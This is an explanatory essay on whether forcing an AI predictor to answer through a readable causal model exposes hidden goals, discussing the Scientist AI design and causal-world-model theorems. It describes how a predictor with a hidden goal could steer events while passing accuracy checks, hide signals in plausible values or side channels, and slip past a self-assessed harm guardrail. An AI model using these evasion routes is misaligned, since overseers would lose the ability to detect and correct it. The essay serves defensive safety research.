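# Whether forcing predictions through an explicit causal model makes hidden goals detectable

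## What does it mean to force predictions through an explicit causal model?

A predictor is a trained system that gives probabilities for questions about the world, such as whether a bank will fail this year or whether a drug will pass its trial. Writers on AI safety call a highly capable system restricted to this job an oracle AI, and some of them prefer it to an agent, which pursues goals by acting. An oracle's forecasts can still affect the world, because people act on them. Developers design the training of the neural networks that produce these forecasts, but not the mechanism that results, and they usually cannot explain why a network gave a particular probability. A predictor might therefore have a hidden goal, meaning an outcome that its outputs systematically favour, that its designers did not specify, and that does not appear in its reports. This definition does not require consciousness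 or intention.

One family of proposals allows the predictor to answer only through an explicit causal model, which is a readable list of variables, the cause-and-effect arrows between them, and the rule by which each variable depends on its causes. Proponents hope that if the system's forecasts served some goal of its own, the variables this goal depends on would have to appear in the list, where a person could find them. The Scientist AI design of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues is the most developed proposal that relies on this hope.

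### How a forecast can steer events

Forecasts about people usually influence events. When publishing a forecast changes the chance of the event it predicts, this is called performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on the problem, gives the examples of stock price predictions that influence trades and climate forecasts that inform policy. Often the whole purpose of predicting disease is to change the outcome.

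Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work through the case of a bank run. A newspaper prints an AI's probability *p* that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers look at it when deciding whether to withdraw their money. Suppose that the true probability, once *p* is in print, is

*p* − 1.5 (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

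The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts comes out exactly right if the newspaper prints it. A predictor that supplied 0.9 instead of 0.1 would have made a run likely and would still pass an accuracy check.

Training for accuracy also favours some self-fulfilling forecasts over others. Predictors are usually graded with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster with no influence on the outcome does best by reporting its honest belief. One such rule, the quadratic score, gives a self-fulfilling forecast an expected score equal to the sum of its squared probabilities. In the bank example, that is 0.82 for a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.52 for a forecast of 0.6, so the rule favours forecasts that make the outcome more certain. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one self-fulfilling forecast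 in which a different, inaccurate forecast scores higher. In their toy simulations, errors above 5 to 10 percent were common.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests some ways a system could come to exploit any of this even if nobody trained it to influence events. Selection among rival models, during training or in the market, could favour models whose forecasts help bring about what they predict. A model trained only on historical data could generalise in an unwelcome way once its forecasts start to affect events. Where people use forecasts to choose between actions, a predictor can sway the choice by misreporting the consequences of one of them.

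An explicit causal model leaves a predictor's incentive to steer outcomes in place and is meant to make the steering visible. Other remedies change the incentive. Armstrong and O'Rorke, in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only the episodes in which nobody saw its answer. In the other episodes the answer was public, and a company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. A network that has learned to predict the undisturbed profit perfectly is therefore wrong when its answer is public, because the actual profit is 30 percent above the forecast. A forecast of 1.75 times the undisturbed profit would have confirmed itself, but the training did not reward finding it.

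### The dam

Take a predictor that tells the operator of a dam how likely a breach (B) is in the coming year. Its causal model has two causes, heavy rain (R), with probability 0.2, and a gate fault (F), with probability 0.1. The two are independent of each other, and an arrow runs from each of them to B. The rule for B gives a chance of breach for each of the four possible cases:

| Heavy rain | Gate fault | Probability of the case | Chance of a breach | Product |
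|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.0072 |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.0180 |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.0160 |
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.0120 |

The products add up to a forecast of 0.0532. The operator orders dam repairs when the forecast reaches 0.10, so the operator does not order them in this case.

A table of correlations could produce the same number. The model is causal because it also predicts the effects of interventions. An intervention, written do(X = x), forces the variable X to take the value x. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard mechanics. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes and some element of chance. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations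 alone. For the dam, do(F = no fault) gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028, and do(F = fault) gives 0.28.

Forcing a value is different from observing it. Someone who sees the dam breach should raise the probability of a gate fault from 0.1 to about 0.53, because the total probability of a breach is 0.0532, and breaches with a gate fault make up 0.028 of that. Blowing up the dam gives no information about the gate, so under do(B = breach) the probability of a fault stays at 0.1.

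A contractor carries out the repairs, and in some years its contract (C) is up for renewal. Suppose an opaque predictor has a hidden goal, and its outputs favour getting repairs ordered in exactly those years. It reports a breach probability of 0.0532 in ordinary years and 0.12 in renewal years, when the operator responds by ordering repairs. This would be hard to detect from the dam's record. If repairs remove any gate fault, the chance of a breach falls to 0.028, so the dam nearly always holds after a forecast of 0.12, and the money looks well spent. C does not appear in the causal model above.

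Interventions can reveal from the outside which cue an agent follows, without any readable model. Déletang and colleagues tested two trained agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. One agent had trained only on mazes in which sand on the floor went with a reward on the left and grass with a reward on the right. The other had trained on all four combinations. While floor and reward still matched, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was on the left. The experimenters then moved the reward independently of the floor. When the reward was on the left, the second agent still went left with probability 0.996, but the first did so with probability 0.536 because it had been following the floor.

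The same test would catch the dam predictor. An analyst changes the contract's status in the input, holds everything else fixed, and sees the forecast go from 0.0532 to 0.12. But the analyst first has to think of the contract, out of everything in the data. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their maze, where identifying the factor responsible can be much harder than finding that something is wrong. A readable list of the variables the forecast depends on would make that search much shorter, provided the forecast depends on those variables and no others.

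### From data to output

Most of the proposals fit one pipeline, though they differ in detail: data, extractor, explicit causal model, executor, output. The extractor writes the explicit causal model, either by reading a trained network or by proposing variables and values itself. The executor uses the finished model to compute the output or choose an action. In the dam example, the data might be weather records, inspection logs and the operator's correspondence. The extractor turns them into three variables, two arrows and six numbers. The executor calculates the sum in the table and returns 0.0532.

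Parts of this pipeline already exist, mostly in work unrelated to hidden goals. WorldCoder, a system that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, uses a language model to write a small Python simulator of a task, which specifies the states, the actions, how one state leads to the next, and the rewards. An ordinary Python interpreter then runs the simulator without the language model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, treats this separation as one of the method's advantages, since people can inspect and replay the code independently of the network that wrote it.

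*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to the dam. It describes a system that estimates which of two competing hypotheses is more likely. A language model writes sentences for and against each hypothesis, and a further prompt collects the distinct factors they mention. The system groups these factors under themes. The language model uses repeated voting to pick the factors that apply to the case, and estimates the probability of the hypothesis given each one. Fixed arithmetic then computes one answer assuming the factors are independent given the outcome, and another from a network that links factors through shared themes, and takes a weighted average of the two. Qiu and colleagues report fewer "unknown" answers and more reliable probabilities than they got by asking language models directly, so using an explicit model needn't make predictions less accurate.

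Two features of this system matter for the safety argument. First, the executor is a few lines of algebra that anyone can check, while the language model chose the factors and supplied the probabilities, so nearly all the judgement happens in the extractor. Second, the arrows run from the outcome to the themes to the factors, the reverse of the dam example, so forcing a factor to some value does not change the outcome. People can read such a network, but they can't use it to predict what repairing a gate would do.

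### Where the idea came from

Microscope AI is an early version of this idea. Evan Hubinger described it in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, as his own interpretation of what Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, believed. Researchers would train a predictive model on a large body of data, then, instead of running it, use interpretability tools to work out what it has learned about the world. They would use that knowledge to decide what to do. Hubinger reports that Olah compared an oracle to Google Translate itself, and a microscope to an interface to all the linguistic knowledge inside Google Translate. If nobody uses the network's outputs, those outputs can't influence anyone.

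Olah thought that people could in principle read a network in full. He pictured something like reverse compilation, which would turn the network into faithful, understandable code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. He also guessed that networks well past human level would use concepts alien to people, and he agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents.

The interpretability company Goodfire has since reported a small working example. It studied how Pleiades, a network that Prima Mente trained on epigenetic data, detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The researchers traced the signal to a class of markers called fragmentomics and used that finding to build a separate, readable classifier. Goodfire says this classifier generalised better to an independent group of patients than the classes of marker in the earlier literature. The example covers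 one narrow diagnostic task and is far from a general predictor.

Stuart Armstrong's proposal, in the post *Force neural nets to use models, then detect these*, adds the requirement that the network use a model. Armstrong was interested in human values, which he thought resided partly in people's mental models of the world, and he wanted to practise finding such models in artificial agents before trying human brains. But many game-playing networks may have no model to find, because they can learn which move to make without representing how the game works. One commenter gave the example of balancing a pole on a cart, where the rule "if it leans left, go left" works without containing any information about the weight of either.

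Armstrong therefore suggested two ways to make the network form a model. The first is to train it to answer questions as well as play the game. The questions are about features that researchers specified beforehand, such as the number of spaceships on the screen. Because training favours simple networks, the network may reuse the categories it built for the questions when it plays. Another commenter doubted that this would be enough, since a network can count spaceships just by recognising patterns, while a model should predict what happens next.

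In the second, more direct way, the network observes the game but doesn't play it. It passes advice to a second player that can react only in terms of the pre-set features, so the network has to translate its observations into those terms. In both versions, researchers would search the network for the model to find out whether it is localised or spread out and whether other functions reuse it. The post describes a plan and reports no results.

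The variant with a second player is the closest precursor to forcing predictions through an explicit causal model. In the dam example, a network with access to all the data would pass only values for rain and gate fault to the second player, which would turn them into a forecast. Anything the network had learned about the contract could reach the forecast only through those values. The features alone aren't a causal model, because the arrows and rules remain inside the second player, where they may be as opaque as before. Later proposals would make the whole structure readable. One of them, Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* of September 2025, aims for a standalone world model in a symbolic language, with no agent on top.

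### A description or a passage

Microscope AI and the second player put the readable model in different places, and much of the safety argument depends on the difference. *From inference to prediction* (2026), an essay on machine learning in science, repeats the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's distinction between transparency, which concerns how a model works inside, and post-hoc explanation, which justifies a result without a full account of the mechanism. An extractor's causal model can be a post-hoc explanation. The network computes its forecast in its own way, and the extractor then writes down rain, gate fault and breach as an account of it. The account may be good, but the network can still output 0.12 in renewal years while the account stays the same, because the forecast was never computed from it.

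In a causal bottleneck, outputs can depend on inputs only through the explicit causal model. Here the executor can use only the listed variables and their rules, so as long as the model on file is the one in the table, the forecast is 0.0532 whether or not the contract is up for renewal. A model that began as a description can later become a bottleneck. Goodfire's classifier came out of a study of another network, but if a clinic diagnosed patients with the classifier alone, every diagnosis would go through the readable model.

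A simple way to tell the two arrangements apart is to edit the stated model. Setting the probability of a gate fault to zero has to lower the forecast from 0.0532 to 0.028 if there is a causal bottleneck, but leaves the forecast unchanged if the model is only a description. A looser version of the same test can be applied to the chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its answer.

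Mixed designs need more care. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, built a forecasting system that combines a probability from a causal graph with the language model's own estimate:

final forecast = α × (graph's probability) + (1 − α) × (language model's estimate).

The weight α grows with the quantity and balance of the causal evidence, and it drops to zero when the graph provides none. Blending makes sense for improving calibration, which was its purpose. But as a bottleneck it has a side channel, a route from input to output that bypasses the stated model. In the dam example, suppose α is 0.6, the graph gives its usual 0.0532, and the language model gives 0.20. The forecast is 0.112, and the operator orders repairs. If the gate fault is removed from the graph and the language model's estimate is held fixed, the forecast drops to 0.097. An inspector who checked only that the forecast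 responds to edits would pass this system, although more than two-thirds of the 0.112 came through the side channel. The size of the response reveals the problem, because the forecast moved by about 0.015, while a true bottleneck would have moved it by 0.0252.

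## Why should a hidden goal have to appear in the model?

The opaque dam predictor raised its forecast from 0.0532 to 0.12 only in years when the repair contractor's contract was up for renewal. It could not have done this without some way of telling those years from the others. The argument for causal bottlenecks generalises from this observation:

1. A system that pursues a goal across changing circumstances has to adjust its outputs to whatever the goal depends on, so its outputs carry information about those things. They are the objective-relevant variables.
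2. In a causal bottleneck, outputs can carry only information that the explicit causal model contains.
3. Therefore the explicit causal model contains information about the objective-relevant variables.
4. Every variable in the model means what its name says, and its value is honest.
5. Therefore the objective-relevant variables appear in the model under their own names, where a reader can find them.

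Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 by a standard result in information theory. Step 1 is a claim about goals, and a series of theorems on agents and causal models partly supports it. The design has to ensure that step 4 holds.

### How much information can get through

Mutual information, I(X; Y), measures in bits how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent. Let C be the contract's status, as before. If the executor computes the output from the contents of the model and nothing else, the data-processing inequality applies:

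I(C; output) ≤ I(C; model contents).

Computation can lose information about C but can't create any. The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that the contents and the output jointly carry about C:

I(C; contents) + I(C; output | contents) = I(C; output) + I(C; contents | output).

The term I(C; output | contents) is the information the output adds about C for someone who already knows the contents. It is zero because the executor used only the contents. The term I(C; contents | output) can't be negative, so dropping it gives the inequality.

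Suppose the contract comes up for renewal one year in four. C can be determined exactly from the opaque predictor's forecast, so I(C; output) equals the full entropy of C, 0.81 bits. If a predictor behaved the same way through a bottleneck, its model would have to contain at least 0.81 bits of information about C. The model on file has the same six numbers every year, so it contains no information about C, and the forecast can't vary with C.

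A working extractor would update some of the numbers each year. Suppose gate faults really are more common in renewal years, perhaps because the contractor neglects maintenance while it prepares its bid, and the inspection logs support a fault probability of 0.15 instead of 0.1. The forecast becomes 0.0658. Step 5 then isn't strictly valid, because the model and the forecast both carry some information about C, which isn't on the list. But that information comes legitimately through a listed variable, and the forecast moves only as far as the gate's condition warrants. Raising the forecast to 0.12 this way would require a fault probability of about 0.37.

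### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four conditions to hold:

- **No side channel.** If the data can reach the output by another route, the executor is no longer working from the contents alone and the inequality doesn't apply.
- **An honest extractor.** It has to fill in each year's values truthfully. An extractor that wrote 0.37 for the gate fault in renewal years would satisfy the inequality while hiding the contract's status in a number about the gate.
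- **A fixed executor.** It has to do the same arithmetic every year. Suppose the extractor wrote 0.1001 for the gate fault in renewal years and 0.1000 in other years. Ordinary arithmetic would turn this into a difference of 0.000025 in the forecast, but an executor that treated the last digit as a signal could turn it into 0.12.
- **Names that mean what they say.** A variable called "gate fault" might have come to stand for a blend of the gate's condition and the contract's status during training.

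If all four conditions hold and the model's rules are correct, the output is an honest forecast and there is nothing to detect. The argument is useful when the rules might be wrong. Suppose the extractor reports each year's values truthfully, but training has distorted the rule for breaches. To raise the forecast only in renewal years, the model would have to include C and an arrow from C to B. A reader would then see the claim that contract renewals make dams breach, and could ask where it came from.

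### Does pursuing a goal require a causal model?

The theoretical support for step 1 comes mainly from Richens and Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They consider an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the world. The world then changes through a local intervention, which reassigns a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as forcing the gate to be faulty. The change can also be a mixture, which applies one of several interventions with given probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best achievable.

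They prove that if the agent's decisions are optimal under every such mixture, those decisions determine the arrows and probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility. This holds for almost all decision problems, except finely tuned cases such as a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but never its average. If the agent has a small regret instead of none, its decisions determine an approximate causal model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

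Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them to find out what has changed. To keep making good decisions, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

Likewise, if a system with a hidden goal kept getting repairs ordered in renewal years however the world changed, its behaviour would have to reflect what determines renewals and how they affect the goal. In a bottleneck, this knowledge would have to pass through the explicit causal model or be built into the executor.

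### Recovering the model from behaviour

The proof is constructive, meaning it gives a procedure for recovering the causal model from the agent's decisions. To see how it works, suppose an agent bets each year on whether the dam will breach, and receives 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong bet. The bet doesn't affect the dam.

An analyst wants to know what chance of a breach the agent's behaviour implies when there is a gate fault but no heavy rain. Under that intervention, the agent bets on no breach. If the analyst forces a breach instead, the agent bets on a breach. Now the analyst mixes the two, applying the first intervention with probability *q* and forcing a breach the rest of the time. As *q* rises from 0 to 1, the agent's bet switches at the point where a breach and no breach are equally likely. If the chance the analyst is looking for is *p*, then

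*qp* + (1 − *q*) = 0.5, so *p* = 1 − 0.5/*q*.

An optimal agent switches at *q* = 0.625, which gives *p* = 0.20, the number in the dam's rule. When rain and a gate fault occur together, the agent already bets on a breach, so the analyst mixes that case with a forced absence of a breach and uses *p* = 0.5/*q*. Repeating this for each case recovers the whole rule:

| Heavy rain | Gate fault | Agent switches at *q* | Implied chance of a breach |
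|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| yes | no | 0.556 | 0.10 |
| no | yes | 0.625 | 0.20 |
| yes | yes | 0.833 | 0.60 |

The chance of a breach changes when only the gate changes, so there is an arrow from F to B. The analyst can then work upstream to find *f*, the probability of a gate fault. With rain ruled out and the gate left alone, the switch comes at about 0.515, which implies a 0.029 chance of a breach. Solving 0.029 = 0.01 (1 − *f*) + 0.20 *f* gives *f* = 0.1. The full procedure works back from the utility in this way until it has covered every upstream variable.

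The analyst needed to know the list of variables and the agent's goal, but doesn't know the goal when it is hidden. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes goal, world model and policy (a rule for choosing actions) as a triangle in which any two can be used to work out the third. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. The paper's own method and the one above derive a model from a policy and a goal. Someone looking for a hidden goal starts with only the policy.

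An analyst who assumes the wrong goal could still find a clue to the hidden one. If the analyst assumed that the opaque dam predictor was aiming for accuracy, its forecasts would imply that contract renewals cause breaches. That causal arrow should look odd, although a predictor with no hidden goal could also produce it by mistake.

### Narrow, weak and self-fulfilling goals

The theorem assumes that the agent copes with every mixture of local interventions on every variable in its environment. A predictor could pursue a hidden goal without being that robust. The dam predictor could recognise renewal years from the word "tender" in the operator's correspondence, much as the maze agent followed the sand on the floor. This might work for years, though it would fail if the operator changed its vocabulary. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have some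 causal knowledge, but less. In a readable model, this might show up as a variable for the word "tender" with no mention of contracts, and the reader would have to infer the link to contract renewal.

The theorem also weakens as regret grows. Weak causal relations can no longer be identified from the agent's decisions, and if enough regret is allowed, even random behaviour meets the theorem's condition. The relevant regret is measured against the hidden goal, and an excellent forecaster could still pursue that goal only slightly. If the dam predictor raised its forecast in one renewal year out of ten, its forecasts would carry about 0.05 bits about the contract, compared with 0.81 before. Step 3 would then guarantee very little, because 0.05 bits is much easier to overlook.

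The theorem's most serious gap for forecasting is that it covers only unmediated decisions, which affect the utility directly but don't change anything else the utility depends on. Ordinary classification and regression are unmediated, but a forecast that causes a bank run or leads an operator to repair a dam is not. A forecaster steers events through mediated decisions, so the original theorem leaves out the behaviour that the argument is meant to catch. Richens and Everitt thought this restriction mostly simplified the proofs and expected that it could be removed.

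*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed this restriction by allowing the agent's decision to affect its utility through other variables. In one example, an AI system controls a sprinkler. Its utility rewards wet grass and penalises using the sprinkler, so the decision affects the utility partly by wetting the grass. The paper's algorithm uses the same switching points to recover arrows and probabilities in problems like this. But it requires optimal decisions, whereas the earlier theorem tolerated some regret. The analyst must also know the agent's utility and the immediate effects of its decision, including their probabilities. For a process that unfolds over time, the analyst needs to know only the effects within the same time step. A fuller version, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World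 Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), later appeared at the NeurIPS conference.

The immediate effect of a published forecast is how people react to it. This is easy to specify in the dam example, because the operator orders repairs at 0.10. In the bank example, the analyst would need to know how withdrawals respond to every probability the newspaper might print. That response is probably among the hardest things to learn about a bank run, but the algorithm takes it as given.

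### Agents that follow instructions

Richens and colleagues approached the problem differently, by looking at agents that can achieve many goals in one environment. The agent's actions change the state of the world, so this result includes mediated decisions from the start. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. When the robot picks one option, its choice shows which it is more likely to complete. By posing many such choices, an analyst can estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. If the agent's success rate is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, the error in the estimate is at most

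√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For *P* = 0.5, the model recovered from an optimal agent that handles sequences of 51 sub-goals has an error of at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as an optimal one, the bound rises to 0.14. Agents that can carry out long plans must therefore have learned a good deal about how their environment works, even if they often fail. In experiments with a randomly generated environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the formal guarantee gave no useful bound on the error. The recovered model still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

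The same paper shows that no such guarantee exists for myopic agents, which care only about the immediate result of their next action. No procedure can learn anything about the transition probabilities from an optimal myopic agent's decisions. This limits step 1 because a predictor could favour an outcome one forecast at a time, without planning. If its goal depended on the contract's status, it would still need to read that status, but it might need to know very little about how the world responds to its forecasts.

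The result for long plans assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment, which no forecaster of bank failures does. As Richens and colleagues point out, it also shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. Both this theorem and the earlier one therefore show that the information has to be present in some form, but they don't imply that a network contains a list of variables ready for an extractor to copy.

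A readable model would also be useful even when plenty of behaviour is on record. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt, shows that an observer can only set bounds on a competent agent's choices in changed circumstances from what it did before the change. Sometimes the bounds rule out an action, because it would be worse than another under every causal model that fits the observations. Otherwise, agents with the same record could go on to behave differently. A trustworthy copy of the agent's causal model would settle some of these cases.

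### A goal that needs no variable

Even if all four conditions hold, the argument does not cover a goal that a constant bias can serve. Suppose the contractor profits from repairs every year, whatever the state of its contract. The dam model lists rain, gate fault and breach, with accurate names and honest values. But training has left each of the rule's four breach probabilities 0.05 too high, at 0.06, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.65. The forecast is now 0.1032 every year, so the operator always orders repairs.

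The bias is the same in every case, so it carries no information about anything, and the data-processing inequality holds with zero on the left-hand side. The system doesn't have to track anything to advance this goal, so a reader who searches the list for a suspicious variable won't find one.

Richens and Everitt exclude such cases by assuming that the best decision depends on the state of the world, since an agent with one decision that is best in all circumstances doesn't need to learn about them. The same difficulty affects an older result, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues note that the "model" in that theorem could be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

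The bias would show up only slowly in the dam's record. The true chance of a breach in a repaired year is 0.028, while the biased model gives 0.078. Twenty years without a breach have a probability of about 0.57 at the true rate and 0.20 at the biased one, so such a run would favour the correct numbers by a factor of less than three.

An explicit model still helps here, because the bias has to be in numbers that people can check. An engineer might compare the model's 6 percent chance of a breach in a year with no heavy rain and a sound gate to the record of similar dams, and conclude that it is far too high. An opaque predictor that reported only 0.1032 would give the engineer no such number to check. But the engineer finds the problem by checking the model's accuracy, and someone who only went through its variables would miss it.

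A constant bias is also less dangerous than a goal that adapts. If the operator raised the threshold for repairs to 0.15, a forecast of 0.1032 would no longer trigger them. A predictor that raised its forecasts in response would need information about the threshold. The threshold would then be an objective-relevant variable, so the argument would apply again. The protection a bottleneck offers therefore depends on how much the goal has to adapt. It is weakest where circumstances are stable and the system always biases its forecasts in the same direction, whether towards alarm or reassurance.

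Other goals depend only on variables that the model needs anyway. A company that sells flood pumps might profit from alarm in wet years, so a rule that exaggerated the effect of heavy rain would benefit it. Rain would be on the list of variables, as the argument implies, but it would also be there in a model with no hidden goal.

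## How does the Scientist AI design use this argument?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build a predictor called the Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say they want predictions to pass through an inspectable causal model whose variables get their meaning from ordinary words used in many contexts. They expect this to make the system's goals harder to hide if it ends up with unstated preferences anyway.

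The claim is more modest than the five-step argument, which concludes that the objective-relevant variables have to appear. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which presents the technical version of the design, weakens the bottleneck further by allowing answers that skip the causal model. It relies more heavily on a separate argument, that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if the effects of the predictor's forecasts have no influence on the training.

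### Facts and claims

People write to persuade, sell and entertain, and much of what they write is false. A network trained to continue their text can pick up their goals along with their knowledge. The Scientist AI design therefore starts by restricting the training data to two kinds of record. A factual record is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else is a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a certain time and place.

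If a sensor on a dam's gate logs a motor current of 40 amps, that is a factual record. A contractor's claim that the gate needs replacing is instead recorded as "the contractor wrote on 3 March that the gate needs replacing", which is true even if the gate is sound. Because the two kinds of record have different syntax, a user can later ask whether the gate is faulty rather than what somebody would say about it. In a spring 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Bengio said that engineers could choose the syntax for a whole data source at once, without judging each statement.

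### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor is a neural network. It takes a statement *y* and a context *x*, and gives a probability that *y* is true given *x*. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior,

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

*D*ₙ is the dataset of *n* records. The prior *P*₀ spreads probability over possible causal models, giving more to those with short descriptions. Updating on the data moves probability towards the models that explain the records well. Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because it depends only on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on what anyone does with the answer, though an honest answer can still be wrong.

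In the Scientist AI design, the posterior averages over more causal models than anyone could list, whereas the dam example had a single recorded model with six numbers. The network only approximates this average. The readable part comes from the Explainer, a trained component that proposes a few statements relevant to the question and can also propose arrows between them. The Predictor gives the probabilities of these statements, and the system averages over the ways they could turn out.

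For the dam, the Explainer might generate the statements "there will be heavy rain" and "the gate is faulty". The Predictor assigns them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and gives the chance of a breach in each of the four cases. The system randomly sets each statement to true or false using those probabilities, records the chance of a breach in that case, and repeats. The average approaches 0.0532, the sum in the original table. The system can do the same with other sets of statements, such as ones about the reservoir's level and debris in the spillway, and average those results too. It can then return the statements with the resulting probability. In the pipeline, the Explainer and the Predictor together are the extractor, and the sampling and averaging are part of the executor.

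When a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include a statement about whether the claim is true. To explain the contractor's letter, the system must give a probability that the gate really needs replacing, and it might add that the contract is up for renewal. This trains the network to use factual syntax in fields such as politics and psychology, where the data consist almost entirely of claims.

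### Answers that skip the Explainer

The Predictor can also answer in a single pass through the network, without the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Daniel Kahneman's fast, intuitive "System 1", and the averaged answer to slower "System 2" reasoning. They write both answers as *Q*(*y* | *x*).

A direct answer has no causal bottleneck. The data-processing inequality therefore constrains the forecast only if every answer has to take the averaged route.

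Even the averaged route may have a gap. Bengio and colleagues do not write out a formula for it, but the ordinary rule for averaging over a set of truth values *z* is

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *Q*(*z* | *x*) × *Q*(*y* | *z*, *x*).

The last factor depends on *x* as well as *z*. If *x* includes the operator's correspondence, the Predictor could find the contract's status there and raise the chance of a breach in all four cases. This would at least leave visible evidence, because to bring the forecast to 0.12 by adding the same amount to each case, the Predictor would have to put the chance of a breach with no heavy rain and a sound gate at about 0.077 instead of 0.01. A strict bottleneck would leave *x* out of the last factor and use *Q*(*y* | *z*), which is accurate only if the proposed statements capture everything in *x* that is relevant to a breach.

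Developers could reduce the problem by requiring the averaged route for every question about harm. They could also compare the direct and averaged answers, since both approximate the same posterior. A direct answer of 0.12 and an averaged answer of 0.0532 would differ enough to be a warning. The 2026 design requires neither precaution.

The earlier version of the design looked more like a bottleneck. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued without equations for a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a separate inference machine that answers questions. In the 2026 version, the Predictor does much of both jobs, and the Explainer is there to save computation. To handle forecasts that influence events, the 2025 paper proposed making predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect,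 while the 2026 Predictor estimates what would happen if the system released a particular forecast.

### The scaffold and the guardrail

Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, queries the Predictor and controls whether its answers are released. One of the scaffold's checks is a guardrail against a harmful event *H* that designers specify. For each candidate forecast, the guardrail queries the Predictor for the probability *p* of *H* if the scaffold releases the forecast and if it withholds it. The scaffold withholds the forecast if release increases the predicted log-odds of *H*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by at least a threshold α.

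Suppose *H* is a dangerous, panicked evacuation below the dam. The Predictor gives it a probability of 0.02 if no forecast appears and 0.06 if the operator publishes a forecast of 0.12 (these numbers are invented). The log-odds rise from −3.89 to −2.75, an increase of 1.14, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 withholds the forecast. When several forecasts would each come true if published, as in the bank example, the scaffold chooses between them using written criteria that people can audit.

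The guardrail gets its estimates of harm from the same Predictor that makes the forecasts. If the Predictor had a hidden goal and underestimated the harm its answers would do, the guardrail would let those answers through.

### Readable agency or coordinated errors

Bengio and colleagues consider the possibility that training produces an optimiser inside the Predictor's weights, a process that steers answers towards some goal. They argue that it could be dangerous in only two ways. Its explanations might contain agentic structure, such as a statement about someone's plan, which auditors could find. Or its explanations might show no such structure, in which case it would have to maintain a coordinated pattern of wrong harm estimates across many questions.

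Finding agency in the explanations depends on the bottleneck argument and its four conditions. The claim about coordinated errors is meant to cover cases that a reader would miss. For example, the extractor that writes 0.37 instead of 0.1 for a gate fault in renewal years never mentions the contract in its explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect training to penalise explanations whose parts do not support their conclusions, but the parts of this explanation do support its forecast of 0.12.

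Training should still penalise the false number because it differs from the posterior. The number also has to be consistent with the Predictor's other answers. If faults are that common, failed gate tests and abnormal motor currents should be common too, so the Predictor would have to distort its answers about them as well or contradict itself. A more ambitious plan would need many more distortions.

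This protection is weakest for small goals. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones. The dam predictor gets repairs ordered with about one wrong forecast every four years, which is probably too few for the argument to cover. Auditors who read the explanations, along with ordinary accuracy checks, would have to find a bias that small.

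### Training without a stake

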